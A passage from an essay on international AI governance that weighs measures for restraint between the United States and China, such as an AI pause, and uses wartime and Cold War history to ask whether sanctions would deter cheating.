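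More modestly, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Patell and Guest think that several weak measures together might be enough when an adversary is unsure. They regard private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", but value regular meetings for negotiating commitments that demand more of each side and for noticing when a rival has stopped believing the existing ones. The Super Intelligence Dialogue could serve that purpose.

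Their case for restraint rests on American self-interest. During the Cold War, they note, the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. But the United States gave up that advantage while its enemy could still destroy it, and the promise they discuss has to hold even after the enemy loses that ability.

### Sanctions in war and in peace

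Armies had few ways to punish a breach of the laws of war except by retaliating in kind. By April 1915 Britain was already fighting Germany and blockading its trade, so when Germany used chlorine gas that month, the obvious response left was to use gas too. States at peace still have most of their options available. The United States and China could respond to a suspected breach by asking questions, then halting a round of tariff cuts, then cutting off chips or minerals, and would still have sabotage and war in reserve.

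A government also has more to lose from each of those steps in peacetime. An army at war lost little by firing back, since the enemy was already shooting. A government at peace that bombed a data centre would start a war, and one that cut off minerals would hurt its own exporters. The Western governments that protested about the Soviet biological weapons programme had many possible sanctions, but they also wanted other things from Gorbachev. Outsiders could have punished Iraq for using gas and mostly did not.

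Unused sanctions therefore deter cheating only if the cheat expects the victim to act quickly and give up something it values to impose them. Britain took about five months to retaliate for the gas attack at Ypres, even though nobody doubted who was responsible. Two years into Gan's pause, a victim would have little more than five months to respond, and it might spend much of that time arguing over whether satellite images and electricity records showed a violation.
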